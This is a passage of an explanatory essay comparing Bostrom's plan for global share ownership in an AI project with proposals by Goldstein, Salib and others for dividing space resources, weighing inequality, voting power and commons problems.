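Bostrom admits that influence would follow wealth, so people in poor countries would have very little, but argues that nationalisation would be even more unequal globally. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that gave each of them an equal stake and foreigners nothing would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

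However, a lower Gini coefficient doesn't mean that the most powerful individuals have less power. If votes matched shares, an investor who owned a thousandth of the company would have as much influence as about 340,000 Americans would have in an ideally democratic national project. Bostrom doubts that a national project would remain so democratic.

Votes may not be proportional to shares, either. In Bostrom's example, there are three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the founders might hold some of the 1,000-vote shares. If those made up 1% of all shares and every other share had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the basic plan doesn't guarantee this.

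An alternative is to give every person in the world one share. The richest 1% own almost half of all wealth, so they would have almost half the votes if votes matched wealth, but 1% if everyone had one share. Somebody would first have to buy out the existing owners or take their shares. If people could sell their shares, many poor people probably would, and the rich would gradually regain control, though the sellers would have the money. If nobody could sell, votes would stay equal, but a woman who urgently needed an operation couldn't sell her share to pay for it. A compromise would let people sell their right to dividends but not their vote.

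Open investment could also conflict with a tax on capital. Bostrom wants governments to promise that they won't impose confiscatory taxes, while Trammell and Patel think only heavy redistribution can prevent extreme inequality. Governments could still tax shareholders in general without singling out the company. But stronger protections for investors' profits would leave later voters less free to share those profits.

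Bostrom points out that exact shares may hardly matter for personal comfort. If even one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave one away, everyone now alive could have about ten solar systems. But the owner would still decide what happened to the other 999. Bostrom intends his plan mainly for the period before full superintelligence and expects people to need new institutions afterwards.

### Dividing resources in space

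Goldstein and Salib discuss several rules for space resources that MacAskill raises without endorsing. Everyone could own the resources in common, governments could ban developing them, or each present and future person could receive an equal share. Goldstein and Salib prefer medium-sized private holdings to any of these, partly because they expect people to overuse resources owned in common.

Suppose ten groups share an asteroid belt. Mining a tonne of metal now is worth 1 to the group that does it, but waiting for better technology would make the same tonne worth 3 in total, or 0.3 to each group. Every group will mine now, although all ten would be better off if they all waited. Goldstein and Salib, citing the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, acknowledge that communities sometimes manage shared resources well by making their own rules. People could also own the belt in common but rent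 each part to a single user, who would have a reason to look after it.

Goldstein and Salib object to very small holdings because a few owners can block a project. If a project needs the consent of 100 owners, each with a 99% chance of agreeing, it will go ahead only about 37% of the time. But an equal division of space needn't create small holdings. With about 20 billion galaxies within reach and 8 billion people alive, each person could have two whole galaxies. The objection applies better to resources near Earth, since billions of people can't each build their own industry around the Sun. Reserving shares for future people would be harder still, because nobody knows how many there will be, and trustees would have to decide for them in the meantime.

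Auctioning galaxies and dividing the proceeds equally would also avoid small holdings. As with a tax on land, nobody could avoid paying by moving the asset. Buyers would probably have to pay before their probes left, because collecting rent from another galaxy would take millions of years.

Sharing the proceeds equally wouldn't give people equal control, though. In the auction with eleven people, the man who wants monuments can win by paying slightly more than the $9 million that the nine wilderness supporters can raise together. If all eleven share the proceeds, each gets about $820,000, but monuments still fill the galaxy. If each person instead starts with an eleventh of the galaxy, he has to persuade the wilderness supporters to sell. Someone who can raise only $1 million to protect a galaxy might still refuse $10 million for her part of it, because she doesn't need any money to keep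 it. If all nine refuse, nine elevenths of the galaxy will stay wild.

In this example, the first allocation still matters after trade, because the nine can refuse offers larger than any they could afford to make. Equal shares therefore protect people who care more about their values than about money, as long as those shares are secure.

A ban on space development would give people time to agree on a fair division before anyone made permanent claims. It would delay the benefits, and some galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. The ban would be hardest to keep if the first settlers were likely to keep what they claimed, because whoever broke it first could gain the most. A limit on the size of early claims would allow development to begin, but it could leave ownership very concentrated. If no claimant could take more than a thousandth of the reachable galaxies, each could still have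 20 million.
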